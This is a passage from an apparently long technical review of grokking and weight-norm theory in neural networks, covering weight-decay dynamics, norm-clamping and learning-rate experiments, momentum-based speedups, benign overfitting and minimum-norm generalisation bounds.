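The difference uᵢ² − vᵢ² shrinks as exp(−2λt), so the starting weights and the condition that the fit stays perfect determine every coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ throughout the slow phase. One could therefore calculate the whole path in advance without fitting any constants. Boursier and colleagues show the loss, the norm and snapshots of the function, but they don't compare the calculated path with the measured one.

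### Larger networks

No published experiment appears to have compared the predicted and actual directions in a large network. The nearest measurement is in Yongzhong Xu's *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), which trained two transformers with AdamW. One had about 150,000 weights and predicted how deeply nested each position is in a string of parentheses. The other had about 1.5 million and translated commands such as "jump left twice" into actions. Each AdamW update is the sum of a rescaled gradient step and a weight-decay step −ηλw.

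Xu took the last five updates to the attention weights, found the direction that accounted for most of their movement, and measured how much of it came from each part:

| Share of the movement from the gradient | Parentheses | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 97.6% | 88.7% |
| At grokking | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Late in training | 87% | 2% |

We would expect the switch at grokking if the weights were moving along a zero-loss set, where the loss gradient is almost zero. In some of the minor directions, the gradient and weight decay opposed each other, which also fits, because the gradient should counter movement off the set. In the parentheses model, the loss curved very little along the main direction after grokking.

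If weight decay alone drove the slow phase, the gradient in that model should not have returned to 87% late in training. Xu attributes this to the smaller model having less redundancy, so that weight decay and the gradient have to share directions.

The main direction of recent updates is also not the same as the predicted direction −Pw, which Xu did not calculate. Adam's rescaling of the gradient changes the prediction too, because P depends on how training descends the loss.

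*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) assumes the predicted path and derives a grokking time from it. In its model, each update after memorisation combines weight decay, mean-zero random noise, and the smallest correction that keeps the network on the zero-loss set. Test answers become correct when a margin crosses a threshold. The formula for the grokking time contains constants fitted to the observed times, so its agreement with those times is only indirect evidence about the path.

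Low-dimensional plots of the path are suggestive but easy to over-interpret. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) discusses a principal-component analysis of transformer weights during grokking, in which a single component captures most of the variance. The first component also captures most of the variance, about 61%, in a long random walk in a high-dimensional space, so this result doesn't require a special mechanism.

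Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, plot the paths of several optimisers on modular addition in a two-dimensional projection of the weights. Their own method first fits the data without weight decay, then switches on weight decay and momentum tuned for the slow phase. Its path crosses the flat region of the loss toward weights with a smaller norm, which is evidence for the first claim. A two-dimensional projection can't show whether this path is the steepest one. The theory behind the method also treats the zero-loss set as flat, so it does not cover what happens when the tangent directions change along the set.

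Musat chose very small networks to make the Jacobian easy to compute, and it had about 649 rows and 2,816 columns. For the simulation's network, with 37,888 weights, it would have about 18,000 rows and 690 million entries, which still fits in an ordinary computer's memory. For larger networks, an iterative least-squares solver can find Pw from products of J and Jᵀ with vectors, without storing J. Researchers could therefore compare the directions in much larger networks than anyone has reported doing.

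## Experiments that vary weight decay or fix the norm

We can test the timing of the slow phase in a network of any size, whereas comparing directions requires the Jacobian. If weight decay alone moves the weights along the zero-loss set, the delay between fitting the training data and generalising should be proportional to 1/(ηλ), as Kim found in a small network. If generalisation depends on the size of the weights, holding their norm at a chosen value should also change when or whether the network generalises.

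### Starting scale and fixed norms

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, made an early and influential case that the norm controls grokking. They trained networks at different fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and plotted the resulting losses against the norm. The training loss was L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero at every norm above some value. The test loss was U-shaped, with its minimum near a norm w_c. A network that starts well above w_c can therefore fit its data quickly while its test loss stays high, until weight decay brings its norm down toward w_c. If the whole weight vector shrinks from its initial norm ‖w₀‖ as exp(−λt), reaching w_c takes time ln(‖w₀‖/w_c)/λ.

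Their simplest experiment trained a small tanh network on 100 examples to imitate another network of the same shape. When the weights started at half their usual size, the network generalised quickly with or without weight decay. When they started at twice the usual size, it never generalised without weight decay, and stronger decay made it generalise sooner. For decay strengths λ between 0.03 and 1, the time to fit the training data did not depend on λ, while the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it.

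Large starting weights also delayed generalisation on ordinary data. With starting weights six times the usual size, a network that classified film reviews fitted 1,000 training examples within 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000 steps. Another network, trained on 200 molecules with starting weights three times the usual size, had a sharp drop in test loss at around 10,000 steps. The second run had no weight decay, so something else must have moved the weights.

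On an addition task, Liu and colleagues kept the norm small throughout training, which almost eliminated the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. The norm can't fall in such a run, so a network can generalise by changing only the direction of its weight vector.

### Sweeping λ and the learning rate

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the timing in 293 runs, most of them on modular addition. They trained one-layer transformers on half of the addition table modulo 97 using AdamW, which applies decoupled weight decay. They used a learning rate of 0.001 and ran ten random starts at each of eight values of λ. They measured the delay as the number of steps between 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy.

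| λ | Runs that generalised | Mean step of generalisation | Squared norm at 99% training accuracy | Squared norm later | λ × delay | Adjusted delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 1,210 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 | 1,260 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 | 1,070 | 447 |
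| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 | 990 | 434 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 | – | – |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 | – | – |

Their theory predicts a delay of ln(V₁/V₂)/(ηλ), where V₁ is the squared norm when the network has fitted the data and V₂ is the squared norm after it has generalised. To test this, they multiplied each delay by λ and divided by the logarithm. This "adjusted delay" should be constant, but it falls from 625 to 434 as λ rises. Without dividing by the logarithm, λ × delay (calculated here from their averages) stays between 990 and 1,260, which is closer to constant. The sweep supports the 1/λ scaling, but including the logarithm of the norm ratio makes the prediction worse.

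The norm ratio also predicts the delay poorly across tasks. On multiplication modulo 97, the delay was 3.5 times as long as on addition, while the logarithm of the norm ratio was only 1.2 times as large. In another sweep, as the modulus rose from 53 to 127, the delay fell by a factor of 3.6 and the logarithm by a factor of 1.7. The delay and the logarithm had a correlation of 0.91 across those runs, but larger moduli also supplied more training examples, which shorten the delay for other reasons.

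Truong and colleagues attribute the failures at λ = 0.001 and 0.01 to the lack of a gap between the two norms, but a simpler explanation is that they stopped these runs after 15,000 steps. If λ × delay stays near 1,100, the delay would be about 110,000 steps at λ = 0.01 and more than a million at λ = 0.001. The runs at λ = 2 and 5 failed because the decay was strong enough to interfere with fitting the training data. Plain SGD already had this problem at λ = 1, where the weights shrank almost to zero and the network never fit the training set. The theorems about the slow phase assume that λ is small, so they don't apply to these cases.

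The learning-rate sweep is harder to reconcile with the theory. At λ = 1, reducing η from 0.002 to 0.0001 should have multiplied the number of steps by 20, but it rose about 120-fold, from 840 to 100,350. Truong and colleagues report a good straight-line fit of the step count against 1/η (R² = 0.92), but that line gives negative step counts at the two largest learning rates. In the limit of small steps, η only sets the unit of time, so almost any mechanism would give a step count proportional to 1/η. The deviation suggests that large steps or mini-batch noise helped the faster runs to generalise.

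### The whole norm does not shrink freely

Truong and colleagues derive the predicted delay by starting on the zero-loss set, where the loss gradient is zero and one step of weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. They then apply this contraction at every later step. But the first step moves the weights off the set, and from then on the loss gradient cancels the part of the decay that points away from the set. As in the general theorem, the squared norm therefore falls at the rate 2λ‖P(w)w‖², which is slower than the rate 2λ‖w‖² under weight decay alone unless the weight vector is tangent to the set.

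In the network f = w₁w₂x, the norm shrinks more slowly when the weights stay on the hyperbola of perfect fits. If the slow phase starts at a squared norm of 4.47, as it did earlier, free contraction would bring the squared norm to 2.05 after a time of 0.39/λ, but on the hyperbola it takes 1.09/λ. Free contraction would also eventually reach a squared norm of 1, which is too small for any perfect fit.

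The same paper includes a lemma that no memorising solution is a resting point, because ∇L = 0 and λw = 0 can hold together only at w = 0. This is true, but it also applies to every other perfect fit, including the one that generalises, so it can't explain why the weights would leave a memorising solution and stay near the generalising one. That depends on whether the decay at a given solution has a component tangent to the set of zero-loss solutions.

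In ten runs at λ = 1, the squared norm closely followed a curve of the form Aρᵗ + C, with ρ = 0.9986, so the part above C shrank by 0.14% per step. Weight decay alone would shrink the weights by ηλ = 0.1% per step and the squared norm by 0.2%, so the measured contraction is about 30% slower. A linear model would not show this slowdown, because the part of its squared norm above the minimum shrinks by 0.2% per step. Truong and colleagues conclude that AdamW amplifies the contraction by about 41%, but they compare the 0.14% with the 0.1% rate for the weights instead of the 0.2% rate for the squared norm.

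Correcting this factor of two lowers the predicted adjusted delay from 1,000 to 500, which is within the measured range of 434 to 625, so the order of magnitude is right. Across 60 individual runs, the uncorrected formula with the fitted rate was off by 35% on average and overestimated the delay in 57. One reason may be that the formula uses the constant C as the target norm, and the fitted curve approaches C but never reaches it.

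### Holding the norm at a chosen value

Changing the weight decay λ changes both the norm and the speed of the slow phase. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) fixed the norm to separate the two. They trained a two-layer network on 40% of the addition table modulo 59, with λ = 1. In ordinary training, the norm rose while the network fitted the data, then fell, and the network generalised when the norm reached about 54.6. This value hardly changed with the amount of training data or the learning rate.

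They then repeated the runs with the same starting weights and data. From a fixed step after the network had fitted the data, they rescaled all the weights after every update so that the norm stayed at ρ × 54.6. The median number of steps until test accuracy reached 90%, over 16 runs, was:

| ρ | Norm held at | η = 0.001 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
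| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network generalised at every norm tested, but it took longer at larger ones. Between ρ = 0.85 and 1.15, the time grew approximately as exp(7.5ρ), so a norm 10% larger roughly doubled it. The same exponent fitted moduli from 41 to 71. Above ρ ≈ 1.25, the growth was slower than exponential. At modulus 31, a network held at ρ = 0.85 did not generalise within the budget. A few runs at ρ = 1.30 had also not generalised after 30,000 steps, which alone would have suggested that a large norm prevents generalisation, but all runs in a separate set with a limit of 160,000 steps did generalise.

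The norm had to stay clamped to have this effect. Rescaling the weights once and then letting the norm change freely altered the time by a factor of only 1.2, even over a wider range of norms, because the norm soon returned to its usual path. Starting from small weights had no lasting effect for the same reason.

**What moves a clamped network.** Weight decay multiplies all the weight matrices by the same factor, and the rescaling reverses this exactly, so λ has almost no influence on a clamped run. With a squared loss, a network that fits its data perfectly would not move at all under the clamp. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for this task, the loss gradient never vanishes, and it keeps pushing the outputs up. Under gradient flow, holding the norm constant then amounts to weight decay of strength

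μ = −wᵀ∇L(w)/‖w‖²,

which adjusts itself to cancel the growth.

In the model with one weight and loss exp(−w), the effective decay is μ = exp(−w)/w. Holding the weight at 5.25 is equivalent to a decay of 0.001, and holding it 10% higher reduces the equivalent decay to about 0.00054. If the delay is inversely proportional to the effective decay, it grows roughly exponentially with the norm. This would explain the shape of the clamp result, but the formula for μ can't give the exponent for these networks because Adam rescales the loss gradient.

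The freely trained networks fit this explanation. They generalised at norms of about 49, 55 and 63 for λ = 3, 1 and 0.3. A norm of 63 corresponds to ρ = 1.15, where the clamped network took 3.3 times as long as at ρ = 1. If the delay scales as 1/λ, reducing λ from 1 to 0.3 should lengthen it by the same factor. Truong and colleagues argue that the delay at high norms is not a regularisation effect, because no weight-decay setting produces norms of 63 to 71. But they based this on a comparison that used only λ ≥ 1, and their runs at λ = 0.3 reached 63. In their experiments on sparse parity, where the network must find the few input bits that determine the answer, clamping the norm high had the same effect as weakening the decay.

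The clamp also worked on a one-layer attention model, where the exponent was about 15, but the total norm no longer clearly controlled the timing when the model included LayerNorm.

A clamped network generalises without reaching the smallest norm, so reaching it is not necessary for generalisation. Clamping can't show whether freely trained weights end at the smallest norm, because it stops the weights from getting there. In the λ sweep, the squared norm after generalisation fell from 1,942 to 266 as λ rose from 0.1 to 1, so those networks did not all end at the same norm. This is expected under cross-entropy, where the norm at which training settles depends on λ.

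The experiment also shows that the norm alone does not determine how well a network generalises. At ρ = 1.15, the network's norm was 62.8 both when it failed on new inputs and thousands of steps later, when it got most of them right. Only the direction of the weights had changed. In a homogeneous network trained on cross-entropy, lowering the loss at a fixed norm tends to raise the normalised margin, which is equivalent to reducing the norm needed for a margin of 1. This required norm may still be related to generalisation, even though the raw norm was the same in both states.

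### Matching the norm while changing the representations

The same group had earlier tested another possible cause. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how evenly the activations in the last hidden layer vary across directions. If pₖ is the share of their variance along the k-th principal direction, out of d directions, the normalised spectral entropy is

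−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ / log d.

The entropy is 1 when the variance is spread evenly across directions and 0 when it lies along one direction. In transformers trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, the entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 by the time they generalised, at 14,360 steps on average. The norm rose and levelled off before generalisation.

The length of this delay is evidence against free contraction. At ηλ = 0.001, free decay over 14,360 steps would shrink the weights by a factor of more than a million. In the λ sweep, nearly the same transformer, with the same η and λ but trained on half of the table, generalised after about 2,100 steps. The amount of training data can therefore change the delay severalfold without any change in 1/(ηλ).

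To slow the fall in entropy, they blended 10% of another example's activations into each example's activations during training:

| Training | Runs that generalised | Mean step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| With blending | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| With blending, norm matched to ordinary training | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

In the last condition, Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights throughout training to match the norm of the ordinary runs. The delay before generalisation got longer, so two sets of networks with the same norm history can generalise at very different times. They conclude that the fall in entropy, rather than the norm, is the main driver of generalisation.

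The first half of this conclusion is weaker than the second. Blending makes the training task harder, because the network must give the right answer from contaminated activations. This changes which weights fit the data, and therefore the path that norm minimisation would take. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that blending could also affect the gradients and Adam's scaling. A fall in entropy is also not enough for generalisation. In one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network without attention, the entropy dropped from 0.76 to 0.15 while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

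The results of the two interventions are compatible because the norm is one of several things that affect the delay. Clamping the norm changes the delay even though the rest of the training procedure stays the same. Blending also changes the delay, though it alters the training procedure and keeps the norm history the same.

### Shortening the slow phase with momentum

If the slow phase is movement along flat directions under weight decay, we should be able to speed it up by choosing the momentum well. GROKtimizer, the two-stage optimiser of Muscarnera and colleagues, does this after it has fitted the data, when it switches on weight decay with a momentum of

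β = 1 − 2√(λη).

At approximately this value of β, the two geometric ratios for a null-space coordinate under heavy-ball momentum become equal. Below it, raising β makes the coordinate shrink faster. Above it, the weights oscillate around their target, and the oscillations die out more slowly as β approaches 1. Engineers call this boundary critical damping.

At the critically damped β, the coordinate shrinks by a fraction of about √(λη) per step instead of λη, so the number of steps falls from order 1/(λη) to order 1/√(λη). With λ = 0.001 and η = 0.01, this β is about 0.994, and momentum does in a few hundred steps what takes plain gradient descent about 100,000. The speedup requires the decay to enter through the velocity, because momentum doesn't speed up decoupled decay.

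Muscarnera and colleagues compared their method with Adam, AdamW, SGD and Muon, a recent optimiser that approximately orthogonalises the update to each weight matrix:

| Task | Measure | Two-stage method | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | validation loss | 0.00004 | 94.2 |
| Addition modulo 31 | test accuracy | 95.1% | 70.1% |
| Sparse parity | test accuracy | 89.1% | 69.6% |
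| Binary addition | test accuracy | 89.5% | 82.9% |
| Random-feature teacher | test accuracy | 84.3% | 78.6% |
| Two-subspace classification | test accuracy | 79.7% | 79.5% |
| Leukaemia type from gene expression | test accuracy | 80.3% | 57.2% |
| Kidney cancer data from gene expression | test accuracy | 97.5% | 89.9% |
| Molecular property (QM9) | validation loss | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The largest gaps come from short training runs. In the regression task, λη was 0.00001 and training lasted 3,000 epochs. If each epoch is one step, plain weight decay has little effect in that time, while critically damped momentum can finish the slow phase. The test labels in this task also come from the minimum-norm solution, so any method that finds it will have a low test error. For modular addition, λη was only 10⁻⁸ at the listed settings, so plain decay would need about 100 million steps, but training lasted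 10,000 epochs. By comparison, the transformers in the λ sweep learned a larger addition table in about 2,100 steps with AdamW at λ = 1. The benchmark therefore shows that the method speeds up the slow phase when decay is very weak, but not that it beats well-tuned strong decay.

The gains on the two gene-expression datasets are more useful evidence, because nobody designed those data to reward a small norm. But both experiments used linear classifiers with few training examples, so they provide little evidence about movement along a curved set. The molecular experiment trained a neural network, but on only 50 molecules, and the spread between runs was almost as large as the difference.

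On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the two-stage method had its largest advantage with ten training examples per class, and the advantage shrank as Muscarnera and colleagues added more. Two small language models improved only slightly when training switched to the second stage. Adam reached smaller norms than the two-stage method in these models, but its validation loss was higher.

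## Whether a smaller norm brings better predictions

The general theorems about the slow phase imply nothing about test error. Whether a smaller norm improves predictions depends on how the norm required to represent the true rule compares with the norm required to memorise the training examples.

### Distance from the minimum-norm solution

In linear regression with random inputs, the link between norm and test error is exact. Muscarnera and colleagues take k training inputs, each a vector of d independent standard Gaussians, and targets w\*ᵀx plus noise of variance σ². They consider a perfect fit w that differs from the minimum-norm solution X†y by a random vector in the null space. When k and d are large and k/d = γ is below 1, the expected squared test error, leaving out the noise in the test labels, is

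(1 − γ)‖w\*‖² + ‖w − X†y‖² + σ²γ/(1 − γ).

The term (1 − γ)‖w\*‖² comes from the part of the true weights in the null space, which can't be learned from the training examples. The term with σ² comes from fitting the noise in the training labels. The squared distance from the minimum-norm solution adds directly to the error, and weight decay removes it in the slow phase.

This formula favours the minimum-norm solution over other perfect fits, but that solution can still predict poorly. With 1,000 weights, 100 noiseless examples, ‖w\*‖ = 1 and initial weights of variance 1, the error is about 901 after the fast phase and about 0.9 after the slow phase. Weight decay has removed 99.9% of the error, but the model is only slightly better than always predicting zero, which gives an error of 1.

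The distance simply adds to the error only because its direction is random. For a particular start, the error also contains −2(Pw₀)ᵀ(Pw\*), where P projects onto the null space, so the error can be lowest before the weights reach the minimum-norm solution. But in 900 null-space dimensions, a random start is almost perpendicular to the true weights, so in the example, stopping at the best moment would typically lower the final error by only about 0.001.

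Muscarnera and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different sizes. The networks all fit the training data perfectly but ended with different norms, and their test loss rose roughly as the cube of the norm. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the loss was cross-entropy. Scaling up all the weights of a homogeneous network of order 3 leaves its predicted classes unchanged, but the loss on its confident mistakes grows as the cube of the scale. Test accuracy also varied with the norm, but the starting scale affects the features a network learns as well as its final norm.

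### When the minimum-norm solution predicts well

The inputs in that formula vary equally in all directions. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, asked which other inputs allow the minimum-norm solution to fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule. Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two "effective ranks" measure how many comparable directions remain after the first j:

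rⱼ = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ⱼ₎ μᵢ)/μⱼ₊₁

Rⱼ = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ⱼ₎ μᵢ)²/(Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ⱼ₎ μᵢ²)

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks are simply the number of remaining directions. Let J be the smallest j for which rⱼ is at least a certain constant times k. Up to constant factors, noise in the training labels then adds

σ²(J/k + k/R_J)

to the expected test error, as long as J is well below k. For the model to learn the true rule as well, r₀ must be small compared with k. So the inputs need a few directions of high variance that carry the signal, and far more than k directions of low variance that can absorb the noise.

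For example, a training set might have 1,000 examples whose inputs vary along 10 strong directions of variance 1 and 100,000 weak directions of variance 0.001. With so many weak directions, the matrix of inner products between the weak parts of the training inputs is close to 100 times the identity (100,000 × 0.001 = 100). The minimum-norm solution therefore fits the strong directions as ridge regression with a penalty of 100 would, recovering about 1,000/1,100, or 91%, of each strong coefficient. The weights on the weak directions fit the noise, but a new input barely correlates with these weights, so they add only about 1,000σ²/100,000 = 0.01σ² to the test error, where σ² is the noise variance.

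If we raise the variance of the weak directions to 1, the implied penalty becomes 100,000 and the model recovers only 1% of each coefficient. If we instead keep the variance at 0.001 but leave only 1,100 weak directions, the noise adds about ten times σ² to the prediction error. The minimum-norm solution fits the training data perfectly in all three cases.

These conditions are hard to meet when the inputs have infinitely many directions. If the variances fall as j^(−α) ln^(−β)(j + 1), the test error approaches the best possible error only when α = 1 and β > 1. Many more cases meet the conditions when the number of directions is large but finite, including any rapidly decaying variances plus a small amount of equal noise in far more than k directions.

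The same reasoning applies to norms other than the Euclidean one. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) gives conditions for an arbitrary norm, and Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, extend results of this kind beyond Gaussian inputs. Suppose the true weights involve only the strong features. Fitting noise of standard deviation σ with the weak features then costs a norm of about

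σ√k / (typical dual norm of the weak part of an input).

The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of the ℓ1 norm is the largest absolute entry. For the minimum-norm solution to match the true rule, the norm needed to memorise errors must be much larger than the norm of the true weights. Otherwise, shrinking the true weights slightly can reduce the norm by more than memorising the resulting errors increases it.

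Barzilai and Shamir prove that, for a wide class of inputs, the minimum-ℓp-norm solution can predict well for every p above 1. The result fails for p = 1: with suitably scaled random ±1 inputs and suitable label noise, the excess error is at least of order σ² log k with constant probability. Earlier work had shown, however, that the minimum-ℓ1-norm solution predicts well on Gaussian inputs.

An extreme case suggests why. If there are so many ±1 features that every pattern of signs across the k examples occurs, the smallest ℓ1 norm that fits a set of errors equals the largest absolute error, whatever the others are. The few examples with the most extreme noise can then determine the coefficients of the strong features. Weight decay on a diagonal network leads to the smallest ℓ1 norm, so this failure can occur at the end of its slow phase.

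### Two nearly identical norms

The choice of norm matters even without label noise. Kur and colleagues study sparse regression with k examples, a much larger number d of features, Gaussian inputs, and true coefficients of 0 or ±1. The number of non-zero coefficients, s, is about k/L, where L = 2 ln(d/k). With 1,000 examples and 100,000 features, s is about 109.

They mix the ℓ1 norm with a scaled ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute coefficient. The cost of β is the smallest value of

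‖a‖₁ + (d/c)·√(2/(πL))·‖b‖∞

over all ways of writing β = a + b, with c a fixed positive number. For c below 1, the estimate that minimises this norm recovers the true coefficients. For c above 1, its error is as large as that of always predicting zero. In both cases the training error tends to zero.

The jump at c = 1 occurs because the estimate switches from the true coefficients to a dense fit. The true coefficients have norm s. The dense fit gives every feature a tiny coefficient of the same size, with signs chosen to match the labels. A short calculation puts its norm at about s/c, which is smaller than s once c passes 1. In this example, a tiny change in the norm being minimized turns perfect prediction into useless prediction.

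Kur and colleagues also ask whether it's worth fitting the data exactly. They compare how fast the test error and the training error fall as the penalty weakens to the point where the fit becomes exact:

| Norm | Target and labels | Effect of the last step to an exact fit on test error |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | noisy labels | rises |
| Euclidean | no noise | no change, relative to the change in training error |
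| ℓ1 | noisy labels | rises |
| ℓ1 | sparse target, no noise, critical number of examples | falls, infinitely faster than the training error |
| ℓp, p between 1 and 2 | sufficiently sparse target, far more features than examples | falls, with or without noise |
| ℓp, p from 1 to just below 2 | target without sparse structure | rises |

In their linear model with noisy labels and ordinary weight decay, a moderate λ is therefore better than the limit λ → 0. They also trained diagonal networks with 10,000 features on 2,000 examples. The improvement close to zero training error was larger when the targets were sparser and when the initial weights were smaller, which makes the network favour a small ℓ1 norm. In transformers trained on modular arithmetic, the improvement was larger at smaller output scales, which they regard as consistent with the theory. They did not measure how long the improvement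 takes in either experiment.

### The cost of memorising a table

Modular addition has no label noise, so a network can fit the training data either by memorising it or by learning the general rule. Any preference for the general rule must then come from the weight norm each solution needs. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the network contains two "circuits", one that has memorised the training examples and one that computes the general rule. The paper calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits, the output scores for each class, with a small weight norm. Weight decay shifts the network toward the more efficient circuit. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network first memorises the training examples and only later generalises, which is called grokking.

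To show that these ingredients are enough, they built a model with two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorising, each multiplied by a trainable strength. When the general table needed less norm to produce the same output and was slower to learn, its strength began to grow significantly by step 2,500 and it replaced the memorising table, while the total norm fell. When the general table needed more norm instead, the test loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, the model generalised without a delay.

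How completely one circuit replaces the other depends on the network's depth. In a network with κ layers, a circuit whose output is scaled by a factor o has squared norm P²o^(2/κ), where P is its norm at o = 1. If κ = 1, the total squared norm for a given output is smallest when the network uses both circuits in proportion to 1/P², so a memorising circuit with twice the other's P² still supplies a third of the output. If κ is 2 or more, the total is smallest when the network uses only the more efficient circuit, the one with the smaller P. Varma and colleagues find that both outcomes can arise in their model.

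The general circuit needs no change when the training set grows, but the memorising circuit has to store each new example. Varma and colleagues therefore predict a critical dataset size below which the memorising circuit needs a smaller norm than the general one.

In matrix completion, we can calculate exactly when the minimum-norm solution changes from memorising the revealed entries to predicting the rest correctly. Suppose every entry of an n × n table is 1 and the model is UVᵀ, so half the smallest squared norm of the weights that produce a table is that table's nuclear norm. The true table has nuclear norm n. A model can also memorise the revealed entries and fill the rest with zeros. If training reveals one entry in each row and column, this memorised table also has nuclear norm n, so minimising the norm doesn't favour either table. If training reveals fewer entries, the memorised table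 has the smaller norm. If it reveals two per row, at positions (i, i) and (i, i + 1) with the last column followed by the first, the memorised table has nuclear norm about 1.27n, and the true table is the only minimum-norm completion. For n = 97, this takes only 194 of the 9,409 entries.

Varma and colleagues confirmed two unusual predictions of their account. They took a network that had already grokked and continued training it on a much smaller dataset, and its test accuracy became poor again. They call this ungrokking. Another network, trained on a dataset near the critical size, improved late but reached only 83% test accuracy. Ungrokking supports the idea that weight decay selects circuits that need a smaller norm, but it is also a clear counterexample to the claim that a smaller norm always brings better predictions. In their theory, the critical size depends on which circuit needs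 the smaller norm, so the strength of weight decay doesn't change it.

Two circuits in a real network may share weights, and then neither has a norm of its own. A direct proof that a smaller norm brings better predictions would have to bound the error of every small-norm fit. Xu and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis of this kind by Mohamadi and colleagues, who studied modular addition in two-layer networks with squared activations and an ℓ∞ penalty. According to Kur and colleagues, one of its results is a gap between the number of examples these networks need and the number needed by kernel methods that treat all numbers symmetrically. In experiments, Mohamadi and colleagues saw gradient descent reach a generalising solution with a small norm, but they did not prove that it does.

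### Quadratic networks with many units

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) also studies networks with squared activations, but follows their training on Gaussian inputs instead of modular addition. A student network learns from labels generated by a teacher network. The number of hidden units in each network grows in proportion to the input dimension D, and the number of examples grows as D².

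The student's output depends on its weights W only through Z = WWᵀ, and ‖W‖² equals the nuclear norm of Z, as in symmetric matrix factorisation. Weight decay therefore biases Z toward low rank, and a teacher with fewer than D units has a low-rank matrix.

Martin and colleagues derive an exact expression for how many examples the student needs to recover the teacher's matrix perfectly as λ tends to zero. This number depends on the widths of both networks and can't be much smaller than the number of free parameters in the teacher's matrix, which is Dm − m(m − 1)/2 for a teacher with m units. Gradient flow reaches the global minimum of the penalised loss if the student is wide enough, which can mean somewhat fewer than D units. With noisy labels, the test error peaks near the number of examples at which a perfect fit becomes impossible and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

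These results link gradient flow, the norm and the test error in a network whose features change during training. The derivation replaces the quadratic inputs with Gaussian ones that have the same covariance and simplifies the equations for long times, so it is not a full proof, although numerical experiments agree with its predictions.

### Weight norm and program length

A smaller norm might help more generally if it corresponded to a simpler function. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, on some fixed universal computer. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for functions of increasing complexity,

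min ‖w‖²/δ² ≈ K(f)/log₂ K(f),

with a ratio that tends to 1. The minimum is over all transformers of a particular type that compute f. Each applies the same block repeatedly until it decides to stop, and its working memory grows by one position per step. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ and no larger than a fixed bound.

At fixed precision δ, every non-zero weight adds at least δ² to ‖w‖², so a network has at most N = ‖w‖²/δ² non-zero weights. Listing their positions takes about log₂ N bits each, and storing their values takes only order N more bits in total. A program that specifies the network therefore needs about N log₂ N bits, so a small norm implies a short program.

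For the converse, Musat encodes a program of n bits in the positions of the non-zero weights. If a b × b matrix has N entries equal to δ and the rest equal to zero, there are more than (b²/N)^N ways to place the non-zero entries, so their positions can encode N log₂(b²/N) bits. With b around n/(log₂ n)², about n/log₂ n non-zero weights are enough to encode the program. A small additional circuit reads the matrix and runs the program. The same argument works for every ℓp norm with p at least 1, because the non-zero weights can all have the smallest allowed size.

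A standard result about short descriptions then bounds the test error. With probability 1 − ϵ over k training examples, every such network that fits them all perfectly, and halts on every other input, has an error rate below

(N log₂‖w‖² + C‖w‖² − ln ϵ)/k

for some constant C > 0. The bound does not depend on the number of weights, but it is very loose at ordinary norms. The small networks in the norm-clamping experiments generalised at a norm of about 54.6. With δ = 0.01, a looped transformer with that norm would have N ≈ 30 million, and the bound would be above 1 for any dataset with fewer than 300 million examples.

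The equivalence also applies only to the smallest possible norm, which gradient descent may not find, and networks with a fixed number of layers can't compute every function that a program can. Musat derives a compression guarantee for the best solution of the penalised loss, but the penalty must be tuned to the complexity of the task. The bound holds whatever the true rule is, so it is useful only if some short program fits the data. If the true rule is more complex than a list of the training examples, the smallest-norm network should encode the list rather than the rule.

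### A weak true feature among noise

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model in which the true rule is simple but expensive. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals εy, so its sign always gives the right answer, however small ε is. The other d features are independent standard Gaussians unrelated to the label. The model is

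f = uv·(εy) + wᵀz,

where z holds the noise features. Training minimises half the average squared error plus (λ/2)(u² + v² + ‖w‖²). If θ = εuv is the contribution of the true feature, the model classifies new inputs correctly with probability Φ(θ/‖w‖), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

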